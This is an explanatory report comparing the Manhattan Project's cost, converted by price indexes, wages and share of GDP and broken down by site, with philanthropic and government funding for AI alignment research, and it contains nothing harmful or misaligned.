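# Comparing Manhattan Project Spending with AI Alignment Funding

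## What is being compared?

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, cost about $2 billion at the time. People often compare that sum with what the world now spends on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Both amounts vary greatly depending on how one counts.

The Manhattan Project's cost in today's money depends on how it is converted. Its $2 billion comes to about $28 billion in 2025 dollars using the GDP deflator, an index of the prices of everything the American economy produces, and about $37 billion using the consumer price index, which tracks the prices of what households buy. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) instead uses the project's spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year). In its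 most expensive year, the project took up 0.4% of American GDP, and the same share today would be about $122 billion a year.

Alignment funding is just as hard to measure, even for one funder in one year. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (roughly, recruiting and training people) at $351 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of the field's funders, gives $409 million for the same funder and year because it adds up two of Coefficient's public grant lists. The bulletin's entries for all funders total about $0.57 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting. None of these figures covers alignment alone.

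### The two efforts

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 under the US Army Corps of Engineers, with British and Canadian help. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, written for Congress, traces it to scientists who feared from 1939 onward that Germany might be building an atomic weapon. President Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December. The National Park Service counts more than 30 sites, but most of the work happened at three. Workers enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and made plutonium at Hanford, Washington, while scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. Nearly 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak. The United States tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945 and dropped two bombs on Japan that August. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of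 the Manhattan Project*, points out that plants for making bomb fuel took about 80% of the project's money and Los Alamos only 4%.

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It has no single sponsor and no end date. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, and some university groups all work on it. Governments also fund it. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Manifund. Because the fund mixes public, corporate and philanthropic money, it can easily be counted twice when spending is added up by type of funder.

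Researchers also move between organizations. In June 2026, members of the AI Security Institute's alignment team joined with Timaeus, a startup working on alignment theory, to form a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). They want techniques that would justify more confidence in the safety of superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Such a move can shift research spending from a government's accounts to a nonprofit's while the researchers continue much the same work.

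### Then-year dollars and present dollars

Then-year dollars are sums as bookkeepers recorded them when the money went out. To turn them into present dollars, an analyst uses a price index, which is a measure of how prices change over time:

present cost = then-year cost × (index today ÷ index then)

Suppose a town built a bridge in 1944 for $1 million, and a price index has risen from 10 to 150 since then. In present dollars, the bridge cost $15 million. An index that follows a different set of goods might have risen from 10 to 200, which would make the cost $20 million. A third method uses the bridge's share of the town's output instead of a price index. If the bridge took 1% of what the town produced in 1944, and the town now produces $5 billion a year, the same share today is $50 million. This figure, called a GDP-share equivalent, measures how much of its income the town was willing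 to give up, not the price of a bridge. The American economy has grown much faster than prices since the 1940s, so the Manhattan Project's GDP-share equivalent is also far higher than its inflation-adjusted cost.

The label "present" also goes out of date. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, drawn from its study of nuclear weapons spending completed in 1998, gives $1.89 billion in then-year dollars and $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. Stine gives $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The two converted figures are close only by coincidence. Stine started with a larger then-year sum, $2.2 billion, because that count runs through 1946 and the Brookings count stops at the end of 1945. Stine then multiplied by 10 to get 2008 dollars, while Brookings multiplied by more than 11 to get 1996 dollars, even though prices were lower in 1996, so the conversion methods must differ. A reader would need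 the year and method behind each figure to see that the two don't agree.

### Total cost and yearly cost

A cumulative cost covers everything spent over a project's life, while an annual cost covers one year, which may be an average year or the most expensive one (the peak year).

A hypothetical laboratory spends $10 million, $40 million, $40 million and $10 million over four years, then closes. Its cumulative cost is $100 million, its average year is $25 million and its peak year is $40 million. A second laboratory spends $30 million every year and has no plans to close. Comparing the first laboratory's total with one year of the second's spending makes the first seem more than three times as big, but the second spends more in an average year.

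Something similar happens in Stine's own table. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion over five fiscal years, or about $4 billion a year. Federal research on energy technology, which Stine sets beside it, cost $118 billion, more than five times as much, but that was spread over 35 years, so its yearly cost was lower, at about $3 billion.

Like the energy program, alignment research continues from year to year, so any total for it depends on when the count begins. Comparing a single year of alignment spending with the whole Manhattan Project, rather than with an average year of it, makes the gap about five times wider.

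The $122 billion figure avoids that error because it represents one year, but that year is the peak, not a typical one. Brookings dates the peak to 1944, while Stine dates it to 1946. Berg and Ho used the figure to estimate how much computing power the United States could buy in a crash program to build more advanced AI, which is what people usually mean by an "AI Manhattan Project". Their calculation does not include spending on alignment.

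### Money promised and money spent

The Manhattan Project's cost is money that had already been spent, while much of what funders publish about alignment is money they have promised or budgeted, which they may pay out over several years or, in some cases, never.

Suppose a foundation announces in December 2026 that it will give a research group $30 million over three years. A list of 2026 commitments would include the full $30 million, but the group spends none of it in 2026 and $10 million in each of the next three years. If the group passes $3 million to a university and the compiler counts that grant too, the list shows $33 million even though the foundation gave only $30 million.

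Real commitments bunch up in the same way. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI safety portfolio in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, but that doesn't mean a year's worth of research took place that month. Approved grants can also far exceed payments. According to press reporting cited by Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had by September 2026 approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programs, not just AI safety, and had paid out nearly $200 million.

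Commitments can understate later spending. Stine records that the original plan for the Manhattan Project was to spend about $148 million between 1942 and 1944, but the final cost was roughly fifteen times that. In a field that is growing quickly, then, this year's commitments are a poor guide to this year's research, and they may be a poor guide to later years as well.

### Alignment and AI safety

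AI safety includes alignment, but also work to prevent misuse, testing models for dangerous abilities, security, and policy. Most published funding figures cover AI safety as a whole.

An institute with a budget of $10 million might spend $2 million on training methods that make models follow their instructions, $3 million on checking whether models can help someone make a weapon, $2 million on protecting models from theft and $3 million on advising governments. The whole budget is AI safety funding, but only the $2 million for training methods is alignment funding. An outsider who sees only the total and calls it alignment funding would overstate the institute's alignment spending by a factor of five.

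*PSA*, a post from June 2026, uses a still narrower definition of alignment: making sure that superintelligent AI shares human values or follows human instructions. It argues that most of the AI safety community does not work on alignment in this sense. The exceptions it names include the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind and, probably, Sequent. The post says it has no firm view on exactly where to draw the line, and its definition excludes much of the work on present-day models that the people doing it would call alignment. Under that definition, the total would include only the budgets of a few small groups, however much the large funders report spending.

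Historical spending figures also depend on scope. Berg and Ho put the peak of the moon-landing era at 0.8% of GDP, counting all of NASA, the American space agency. Stine puts it at 0.4%, counting only the Apollo program within NASA. The Manhattan Project figure depends on whether the factories are counted. The full $2 billion includes their construction, so comparing it with spending on alignment research means comparing an industrial program with a research field.

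Counting people gives a check on spending figures. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), or one person's full working time, so two researchers who each spend half their week on alignment make one FTE. A rough count for 2025 came to about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. It was based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and may well miss company employees who work on safety only part of the time. An outsider can also estimate what a company spends on safety by multiplying its safety FTEs by the cost of employing each one.

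### What the comparison needs

A fair comparison needs the same kind of quantity on both sides:

| Basis | Manhattan Project | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| One year's money | Average-year and peak-year cost, in present dollars | Money spent in a named year by philanthropies, governments and companies |
| Research only | The portion booked to Los Alamos and to research and development | Alignment research, separate from the rest of AI safety |
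| Weight in the economy | Peak-year cost as a share of GDP | The same year's spending as a share of GDP |
| People | Scientific and technical staff, apart from construction and plant workers | FTEs in technical work |

The Manhattan Project's total cost is still necessary because the other money figures in its column derive from it or from the accounts behind it, but AI alignment has no equivalent total because the field is still running. Where funders publish only commitments, the best available substitute is to spread each grant over the years it covers. Where they publish only a figure for AI safety as a whole, that figure can serve as an upper limit on what they gave to alignment, provided that their grant lists are complete.

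## What did the Manhattan Project's money pay for?

Most of the money paid for factories. The standard breakdown covers spending through the end of 1945 and comes from an appendix to *The New World*, a history of the US Atomic Energy Commission by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. The amounts below are as listed by Brookings and are not adjusted for inflation. The last column, from Wellerstein, shows how much of each amount Hewlett and Anderson classed as "plant", which roughly means construction and equipment.

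| Site or item | What it did | Cost ($ million) | Share of total | Plant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, total | Enriched uranium | 1,188.4 | 63% | 74% |
| – K-25 | Enrichment by gaseous diffusion | 512.2 | 27% | 89% |
| – Y-12 | Enrichment by electromagnets | 477.6 | 25% | 63% |
| – Headquarters and central utilities | Served the whole Oak Ridge site | 156.0 | 8% | 65% |
| – Clinton Laboratories | Ran a small experimental reactor | 26.9 | 1% | 44% |
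| – S-50 | Slight enrichment by heat, to feed the other plants | 15.7 | 1% | 68% |
| Hanford | Made plutonium | 390.1 | 21% | 87% |
| Special operating materials | Uranium, graphite, fluorine and other supplies | 103.4 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | Designed and built the bombs | 74.1 | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | Research listed apart from the main sites | 69.7 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | Administration | 37.3 | 2% | 61% |
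| Heavy water plants | Made a backup material for reactors | 26.8 | 1% | 59% |
| **Total** | | **1,889.6** | **100%** | **73%** |

K-25 alone cost almost a third more than all of Hanford because the uranium needed for a bomb is hard to separate from the rest. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a uranium bomb needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them using a tiny difference in weight. At K-25, workers pumped a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, because the lighter molecules crossed each one only slightly faster. At Y-12, powerful magnets bent streams of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms followed a tighter curve into a separate collector.

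The Oak Ridge plants ended up working in sequence. According to Wellerstein's encyclopedia article *The Manhattan Project*, S-50 raised the proportion of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.86%, K-25 to 23%, and Y-12 finally to an average of 84%.

Hanford avoided the separation problem by making a different element, plutonium. General Leslie Groves, the officer in charge of the project, described the process in an April 1945 memorandum to Secretary of War Henry Stimson (Groves (1945), *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). Operators left cylinders of uranium inside a large block of graphite for about three months, during which some of the uranium turned into plutonium, and chemists could then extract it. Groves also explained that planners chose to build three major plants at once because they expected at least one method to fail. The heavy water plants were a further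 precaution, in case graphite didn't work.

### Construction and running costs

Hewlett and Anderson put $1,382.0 million under "plant" and $507.6 million under "operations" but define neither term. Wellerstein's best guess is that plant means construction and other one-off costs, such as large purchases of materials, and operations means day-to-day costs, such as wages and electricity.

On that reading, the split depends partly on when each plant started up. Y-12 accounts for $177 million of operations spending, more than a third of the project's total. K-25, the project's largest factory, cost more to build but had only just opened, and it accounts for only $54 million. In April 1945, Groves reported that Y-12 was the only plant that had yet enriched uranium to the purity a bomb required, and that contractors were still completing sections of K-25. If the accounts had covered a few more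 years, K-25's operating costs would have kept rising and the plant share of total spending would have fallen below 73%.

It also makes the cost of a single bomb hard to state. Brookings divides spending up to August 1945 by the four bombs the project had produced or nearly produced by then, which spreads the cost of the factories over only those four. But the factories could keep producing, and Groves expected to have a plutonium bomb ready every ten days from late August. Each of those would have added little cost beyond materials and labor. The exact amount is unclear because, as Wellerstein notes, hardly anyone at the time kept the records needed to work it out.

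J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that he deplored the tendency of scientists, himself included, to pretend that they had done the job with their own hands. He said there would have been no bomb without scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." The German program supports his point. Wellerstein argues that German scientists understood much of the physics, though they made mistakes, and that Germany never came close to building the industry needed to make a bomb.

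### The research portion

The simplest estimate of what the project spent on research adds the line for Los Alamos to the line for research and development:

(74.055 + 69.681) ÷ 1,889.604 = 143.736 ÷ 1,889.604 ≈ 7.6%

There is a good case for also counting Clinton Laboratories, the experimental site at Oak Ridge, as research spending. Including it brings the research portion to $170.7 million, or 9.0% of the total.

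Both percentages are rough because the accounts sort costs mainly by site and do not list research separately. The percentages include some costs that were not for research, since Los Alamos made the bombs as well as designing them, and half of its cost was plant. Counting only Los Alamos's operating costs and the whole research and development line would lower the share to 5.6%.

Research money usually goes mostly on salaries, yet Hewlett and Anderson class 91% of the research and development line as plant. They may have treated early research as a one-off cost of building the factories, or the money may have gone on laboratories and equipment, but the published breakdown doesn't show which.

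A larger problem is that research also went on inside the factories. In the summer of 1944, with spending near its height, engineers still had no suitable barrier for K-25, and without one the most expensive plant in the project would have been useless. Hanford was short of usable uranium slugs for its reactors, and Y-12 was having trouble starting up. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which reprints a history by the Department of Energy, lists all three problems as threats to the whole effort. Solving them took engineering research, and at least some of the cost was probably recorded under K-25, Y-12 and Hanford.

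The Army's internal history also suggests that it regarded research as one part of building each plant. Groves commissioned the history in late 1944, and it eventually ran to 36 volumes, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*. The file list at The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, shows separate volumes on research for K-25, for the electromagnetic project and for the plutonium reactors, each next to volumes on design, construction and operation. This shows how the Army organized its history, but it is only indirect evidence of how its bookkeepers charged people's time.

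K-25, Y-12 and Hanford together cost $1,379.9 million. If a tenth of that was engineering research, the research share of the project's spending would nearly double, from 7.6% to about 15%. The $143.7 million figure is still the most useful for a comparison with a research field, because it requires no guess about how much of the plant spending was research, but it is more likely to be too low than too high.

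### How the budget grew

The first payment was $6,000 from the Army and Navy for experimental materials, which a government committee on uranium reported receiving in February 1940, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account the government released in 1945. In December 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, estimated that engineering plans and pilot plants would cost $4 million to $5 million. Smyth adds that Bush wanted the Army to take over once full-scale construction began. By Wellerstein's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on fission research from 1939 to 1941, as much as the Army spent on the project every six days in 1944.

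Estimates for the full project were also far too low. The original $148 million plan that Stine cites was soon out of date. In December 1942 Bush wrote to President Roosevelt asking him to approve an all-out effort, and guessed that it would cost $400 million, which he admitted was "a serious figure" (quoted in Wellerstein (2013), *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*). Roosevelt approved the plan on December 28. According to the Department of Energy's history, as reprinted by Atomic Archive, Bush's report instead itemized $500 million. The project ended up costing between about four and five and a half times Bush's estimate, depending on which estimate and which final total one uses.

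Secrecy made it easier for the budget to grow. Bush warned Roosevelt that defending a request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", so the early money came from funds the president could spend at his discretion. Wellerstein argues that the total rose with little outside scrutiny as the work became harder and more expensive. The scale of war spending also helped to hide the project's budget. By Wellerstein's estimate, only about $7 of every $1,000 the United States spent on the war went to the bomb.

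By early 1944 the project needed more money than the Army could find without help from Congress. Stine writes that in February 1944 congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a blank check while, by Groves's account, knowing none of the details. Congress authorized $800 million that year in an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Groves's April 1945 list of the members of Congress who knew the project's general purpose has seven names.

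The arrangement was under strain by the following winter. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, described the problem to Stimson in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945), dated February 25. The money had come from the Army Corps of Engineers' budget and from a fund called "Expediting Production", which was running short. Two weeks earlier, Patterson had asked a House subcommittee for permission to move other War Department money into the fund, and told it that the project had already cost $1.2 billion. The members did not object, although Patterson declined to answer several of their questions. Other congressmen had heard rumors of waste and expensive housing, and one of them, Albert Engel of Michigan, threatened to demand an investigation. The memo recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, hoping this would satisfy him for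 the time being.

### The count through 1946 and the peak year

The table ends in 1945, while Stine's $2.2 billion includes 1946. The Army's monthly record, as reported in Statista's *Monthly expenditure of the Manhattan Project from August 1942 to December 1946* (2023), gives a total of $2.19 billion through December 1946. Subtracting the total through 1945 leaves about $0.3 billion for 1946, the last year before the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over.

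Early research does not explain the difference, because the monthly record's first entry, for August 1942, includes everything that the civilian research agencies had spent before then, according to Wellerstein. The monthly record also shows that the project's spending did not reach $2.2 billion until more than a year after Japan surrendered, although the Department of Energy history that Atomic Archive reprints gives that figure as the cost "by the end of the war".

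Brookings puts the project's spending at $20 billion through August 1945 and $21.6 billion through December, both in 1996 dollars. In then-year dollars, the August figure is about $1.75 billion and the December figure about $1.89 billion. The Army's whole period in charge cost $2.19 billion, so roughly $0.44 billion, or a fifth, was spent in the sixteen months after the two bombings, when the plants were still running and Los Alamos was still assembling weapons. A figure close to $1.89 billion, or slightly below it, is therefore a better estimate of what it cost to build the first atomic bombs.

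The same record clearly supports Brookings's date of 1944 for the most expensive year over Stine's date of 1946. Monthly spending had reached $100 million by mid-1944, according to Atomic Archive. It peaked in the middle of that year and declined over 1945, according to Statista. The Army spent an average of $2.5 million a day in 1944, or about $915 million for the year, three times what was left for 1946.

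Federal fiscal year 1946, which ran from July 1945 to June 1946, was not the peak year either. Even if the project had spent $100 million in each of July and August 1945 and all of the remaining $440 million by June, the total for that fiscal year would have been $640 million. Stine's date is probably a mistake in a table note, but anyone who used it to look up GDP or federal spending for the peak year would divide by the wrong year's figure.

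These figures, combined with what Patterson told Congress, show roughly how spending changed over time. The project spent between $0.2 billion and $0.3 billion through the end of 1943, about $0.9 billion in 1944 (nearly half of all spending through 1945), between $0.7 billion and $0.8 billion in 1945, and about $0.3 billion in 1946.

### Costs outside the accounts

The Manhattan Project's accounts omitted or understated some of the bomb's costs. One omission was Project Silverplate, the Army Air Forces program to deliver the bomb, which modified 46 B-29 bombers, trained their crews and supported them on Tinian, the Pacific island from which they flew. Brookings puts Silverplate's cost at $76 million in 1996 dollars. At the conversion rate Brookings uses for the rest of the project, that was about $6.7 million at the time, equal to 0.4% of the project's total.

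That sum probably leaves out the price of the planes. At the roughly $640,000 per plane that Wellerstein quotes, 46 of them would add $29 million. Charging the whole B-29 program to the Manhattan Project would be unreasonable, because the Air Forces built nearly 4,000 of the bombers and used almost all of them for other things. The program cost about $3 billion, more than the atomic bomb, so including all of it would more than double the project's cost.

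Britain and Canada also contributed. Britain sent scientists to every Manhattan Project facility, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), and British calculations in 1941 had helped to persuade American officials that a bomb was feasible. The American accounts do not give a cost for that work, but Groves describes a $25 million trust that the American and British governments set up to buy uranium and similar materials abroad, with each advancing half. Canada's contribution is harder to separate because the American total already includes the heavy water plant at Trail, British Columbia.

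The accounts also leave out part of what the soldiers' work was worth. The Army assigned technically trained soldiers to the project at military pay, so any amount recorded for their work is less than civilians with the same skills would have cost. No good estimate of the difference seems to exist.

Y-12's magnets needed huge coils of wire, normally made from copper, but the war had made copper scarce, so the Treasury lent the project silver instead. We Are The Mighty's *The insane costs of the first atomic bombs*, on a website about military life and history, puts the amount at 14,000 tons. Because the silver was borrowed, the project never paid its purchase price. A private company building the same plant would have had to buy the silver, or at least pay interest on its value for several years.

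Priority access to materials may have been worth more than any of these, though the accounts don't show its value. During the war, American manufacturers had to fill orders according to government priority ratings. The project's overall rating started fairly low, partly to avoid attracting attention, and rose in two steps to AA-1 in July 1944. But from September 1942, the project could put the top rating, AAA, on individual orders that it could not otherwise get filled in time. It could also buy machine tools without the usual approval, and it obtained hundreds of special directives that moved its orders up the queue or kept their place in it. The Manhattan District (1947) wrote of this priority in its history of the system that "without it, the project could not have succeeded".

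A high priority rating got the project its goods sooner, and much of the burden fell on other military programs, which waited longer for theirs. According to Wellerstein, one 1943 estimate was that the project was using more than half of the Army's construction labor and steel. A peacetime program with the same $1.9 billion would have had to outbid other buyers for labor and steel, and could not have bought as much.

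## What is the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money?

The United States spent $1.89 billion on the Manhattan Project through the end of 1945. That is about $27 billion in 2025 dollars using one official price index and about $35 billion using another. The same share of today's economy would be about $259 billion. All three figures are calculated correctly, but they measure different things, and people often quote one as if it measured another.

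### Two price indexes

The best single starting year for a price-index conversion is 1944, when the Manhattan Project spent the most, and the latest full year to convert to is 2025.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that measures GDP, calculates the GDP deflator on a scale where 2017 is 100. FRED's *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)*, a table in the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts it at 8.890 for 1944 and 128.986 for 2025:

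$1.8896 billion × (128.986 ÷ 8.890) = $1.8896 billion × 14.51 ≈ $27.4 billion

For the consumer price index (CPI), the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-* gives annual averages of 17.6 for 1944 and 321.9 for 2025:

$1.8896 billion × (321.9 ÷ 17.6) = $1.8896 billion × 18.29 ≈ $34.6 billion

The $7 billion gap built up over 81 years, as consumer prices rose by an average of about 3.7% a year and the deflator by about 3.4%. Roughly three-quarters of the gap has appeared since 1980. The measures diverge partly because the deflator includes business equipment such as computers, which has become cheaper relative to most other things, while the CPI gives heavy weight to housing. BEA also updates the deflator's weights every year as spending shifts, whereas the CPI keeps its basket of goods fixed for longer, so it is slower to reflect shoppers switching to something cheaper.

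The deflator fits this project better because most of the money went on factories and their equipment, which households don't buy. However, it averages prices across the whole economy, and no published index specifically covers uranium enrichment plants.

Because the spending ran over several years, converting each year's spending at that year's prices is more careful than using 1944 prices for the whole sum. With roughly $0.25 billion through 1943, $0.915 billion in 1944 and $0.725 billion in 1945, the total is $27.2 billion with the deflator and $34.4 billion with the CPI, less than 1% below the results using only 1944 prices. Extending the end date makes a bigger difference, since adding about $0.3 billion for 1946 raises the totals to $31.0 billion and $39.3 billion.

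Prices in 1944 are a fair guide to what the Manhattan Project's money bought, despite wartime price controls. Low official prices mislead mainly when buyers can't get goods at those prices, and the project usually could, thanks to its priority ratings. The deflator did jump 13% between 1945 and 1946, as the government lifted most of the controls, which suggests that official prices during the war were artificially low. Someone who distrusted them could treat the entire $1.89 billion as 1946 money and get only $23.7 billion in today's money.

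### Why published figures disagree

The widely quoted figures of about $28 billion and $37.3 billion both start from a cost of "nearly $2 billion". The first uses the deflator, and the second uses a Minneapolis Fed series that extends consumer prices back to 1800. They also seem to start from different years. Converting $2 billion from 1945 with the deflator gives $28.3 billion, while the CPI comes closest to the second figure when converting from 1943, which gives $37.2 billion. If both conversions started from 1944, the results would be $29.0 billion and $36.6 billion, so the choice of index explains about $7.6 billion of the gap and the starting years explain most of the rest. Rounding $1.89 billion up to $2 billion adds 6% to each figure, which widens the gap slightly in dollars.

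Stine used the GDP price index to estimate the cost at $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The current GDP deflator gives nearly the same result, converting $2.2 billion in 1944 dollars to $21.8 billion in 2008 dollars.

The Brookings figure of $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars is much harder to explain. With today's official series, $1.89 billion in 1944 becomes $14.5 billion in 1996 dollars using the deflator and $16.8 billion using the CPI. The Brookings table gives 1944 as its base year but doesn't name its index. Brookings may have used an index for military or government purchases, but that is a guess. It seems to have converted the cost of the whole war in much the same way. It puts that cost at $3.3 trillion in 1996 dollars, and Stan Norris, commenting under Wellerstein's post on the project's price, gives the Pentagon's total as $288 billion before adjusting for inflation. The ratio is about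 11.5, close to the 11.4 for the bomb. Comparisons between Brookings figures should therefore be reliable, even though the dollar amounts are high.

Updating the Brookings figure of $21.6 billion from 1996 to 2025 dollars gives $41 billion with the deflator and $44 billion with the CPI. Both results are far above what the same index gives when applied directly to the then-year cost of $1.89 billion, but this is easy to miss because each looks like an ordinary inflation adjustment. It is safer to start from the then-year cost each time than to update an earlier conversion.

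### Converting by wages

Wellerstein instead converted the cost using the pay of production workers, which he calls a "production line" labor deflator, because most of the project's work was construction. This turned $1.89 billion in 1945 dollars into $30.06 billion in 2012 dollars, a multiplier of 15.9. Over the same years the CPI rose 12.8-fold and the GDP deflator 10.2-fold, so they would have given $24.1 billion and $19.3 billion.

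The wage figure is higher because pay rose faster than prices. Suppose that building part of a plant took a million hours of work in 1945, at $1 an hour. On Wellerstein's index, paying people for the same hours in 2012 would have cost $15.9 million. Consumer goods that cost $1 million in 1945 would have cost $12.8 million in 2012.

A wage conversion is useful for estimating how much labor the money could hire. It is less useful for estimating what the same plant would cost to build today, because workers with modern machinery would need fewer hours and the project also paid for uranium, graphite, electricity and equipment. Production workers' pay is also the wrong wage to use for a field that mostly hires researchers.

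Wellerstein's $30 billion is in 2012 dollars, while the deflator's $27.4 billion is in 2025 dollars, so quoting them side by side would make the two methods seem to give similar results. Adjusting Wellerstein's figure to 2025 dollars with the CPI gives $42 billion, but this combines a wage conversion up to 2012 with a price conversion after it. Wages rose faster than consumer prices from 2012 to 2025, so using wages throughout would give a higher figure.

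### Share of the economy

The GDP-share method doesn't use a price index:

GDP-share equivalent = (spending then ÷ GDP then) × GDP today

Stine puts the project's most expensive year at 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal outlays, meaning everything the federal government spent that year. The project spent about $915 million in 1944, its true peak year. American GDP in 1944 was $224.4 billion, according to DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*, a copy of BEA's figures:

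$0.915 billion ÷ $224.4 billion ≈ 0.41%

So Stine's percentage is right for 1944, even though a table note dates the peak to 1946. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDPA)* puts 1946 GDP at $227.5 billion, and that year's spending of about $0.3 billion was only 0.13% of that.

The share of federal outlays also fits 1944. If $915 million was 1% of outlays, the government spent about $92 billion that year, or 41% of GDP, which is plausible at the height of the war.

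GDP in 2025 was $30.76 trillion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*. Applying the 1944 share gives:

0.4077% × $30,762 billion ≈ $125 billion

Berg and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, got a slightly lower figure, $122 billion, because they rounded the share to 0.4% and used a GDP figure that must have been about $30.5 trillion. The 1944 spending figure is also rounded, since it comes from an average of $2.5 million a day. Allowing for that, the answer is between about $123 billion and $128 billion, so $122 billion is a reasonable approximation.

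One percent of federal outlays is a smaller figure, roughly $70 billion in 2025, when federal spending was a little under a quarter of GDP. A share of the budget measures how much priority the government gave the project relative to its other spending, most of which went to World War II in 1944.

By the same method, the whole project's cost through 1945 was 0.84% of 1944 GDP, equivalent to $259 billion in 2025. Including 1946 raises the share to 0.98% and the equivalent to $300 billion. Both percentages divide several years of spending by one year's GDP, so they aren't annual rates. Spread over the four years from 1942 to 1945, the cost through 1945 averaged about 0.21% of GDP a year, or about $65 billion a year today.

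The war also made GDP unusually large. The usual 0.4% is the project's share of a fully mobilized economy, and the same work would have been a noticeably heavier burden in peacetime. FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*, which adjusts for price changes, shows that output grew 77% between 1940 and 1944 and then fell 13% by 1947. The project's peak-year spending, which was 0.41% of GDP, would have been 0.72% in an economy the size of 1940's and 0.47% in one the size of 1947's. That 0.47% is about $145 billion on today's scale.

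The bomb was far from the largest expense of the war, though. Brookings estimates that, in 1996 dollars, the bomb cost $20 billion through August 1945, compared with $64 billion for tanks and $31.5 billion for conventional bombs, mines and grenades.

### Why the methods diverge

The GDP-share equivalent of the total, $259 billion, is more than nine times the deflator figure of $27.4 billion. The cause is economic growth. GDP in dollars rises when prices rise and also when the country produces more, so its growth since 1944 splits into two parts:

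growth in GDP = growth in prices × growth in output

137.1 ≈ 14.5 × 9.4

Prices, as measured by the deflator, are 14.5 times as high as in 1944, and the economy produces 9.4 times as much. Converting with the deflator adjusts only for prices, while the GDP-share method also adjusts for the growth in output, so its result is 9.4 times as large for any sum from 1944. For example, the $915 million spent in the peak year is $13.3 billion with the deflator and $125 billion as a share of GDP. The GDP-share result is about 7.5 times the CPI result, because the CPI rose faster than the deflator.

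Output grew partly because the US population grew by a factor of 2.4, from about 140 million in 1945 (Wellerstein's figure) to about 340 million now. Output per person has also risen almost fourfold.

The Manhattan Project cost about $13.50 per American, or $196 in 2025 prices. But Americans had far smaller incomes then, and $13.50 was 0.84% of GDP per person. The same percentage of GDP per person today is about $760.

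### The results together

The table shows the main conversions alongside published figures. Figures without a named source are calculated from the official series, using 1944 as the starting year unless the table gives another method.

| Method | Scope | Then-year cost | Converted cost | Year of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP deflator | Total through 1945 | $1.89 billion | $27.4 billion | 2025 |
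| GDP deflator, year by year | Total through 1946 | $2.19 billion | $31.0 billion | 2025 |
| GDP deflator | Peak year, 1944 | $0.915 billion | $13.3 billion | 2025 |
| CPI | Total through 1945 | $1.89 billion | $34.6 billion | 2025 |
| CPI, year by year | Total through 1946 | $2.19 billion | $39.3 billion | 2025 |
| CPI | Peak year, 1944 | $0.915 billion | $16.7 billion | 2025 |
| Production workers' pay, Wellerstein | Total through 1945 | $1.89 billion | $30.1 billion | 2012 |
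| GDP price index, Stine | Total through 1946 | $2.2 billion | $22 billion | 2008 |
| Unnamed index, Brookings | Total through 1945 | $1.89 billion | $21.6 billion | 1996 |
| GDP share, 0.41% | Peak year, 1944 | $0.915 billion | $125 billion | 2025 |
| GDP share, 0.4%, Berg and Ho | Peak year | Not given | About $122 billion | 2025 |
| GDP share, 0.84% | Total through 1945 | $1.89 billion | $259 billion | 2025 |
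| GDP share, 0.98% | Total through 1946 | $2.19 billion | $300 billion | 2025 |

The 2025 values are not final. In its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), BEA scheduled revisions to GDP from early 2021 onward for release starting September 30, 2026. The table uses GDP and deflator values from before that date. Such revisions are usually small. If BEA raised its estimate of 2025 GDP by 1%, the peak-year equivalent would rise by a little over $1 billion.

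### Which figure to use

A price index is the right tool for working out what the project's money would buy today. A modern research budget with the same purchasing power would be about $27 billion over the project's life, or $13 billion in its biggest year. The CPI figures are also defensible, particularly for readers who think of money in terms of household spending, as long as they are labeled as CPI figures. None of these figures is an estimate of what it would cost to build an atomic bomb today, because engineers now know that it can be done and have enrichment methods that the wartime project did not.

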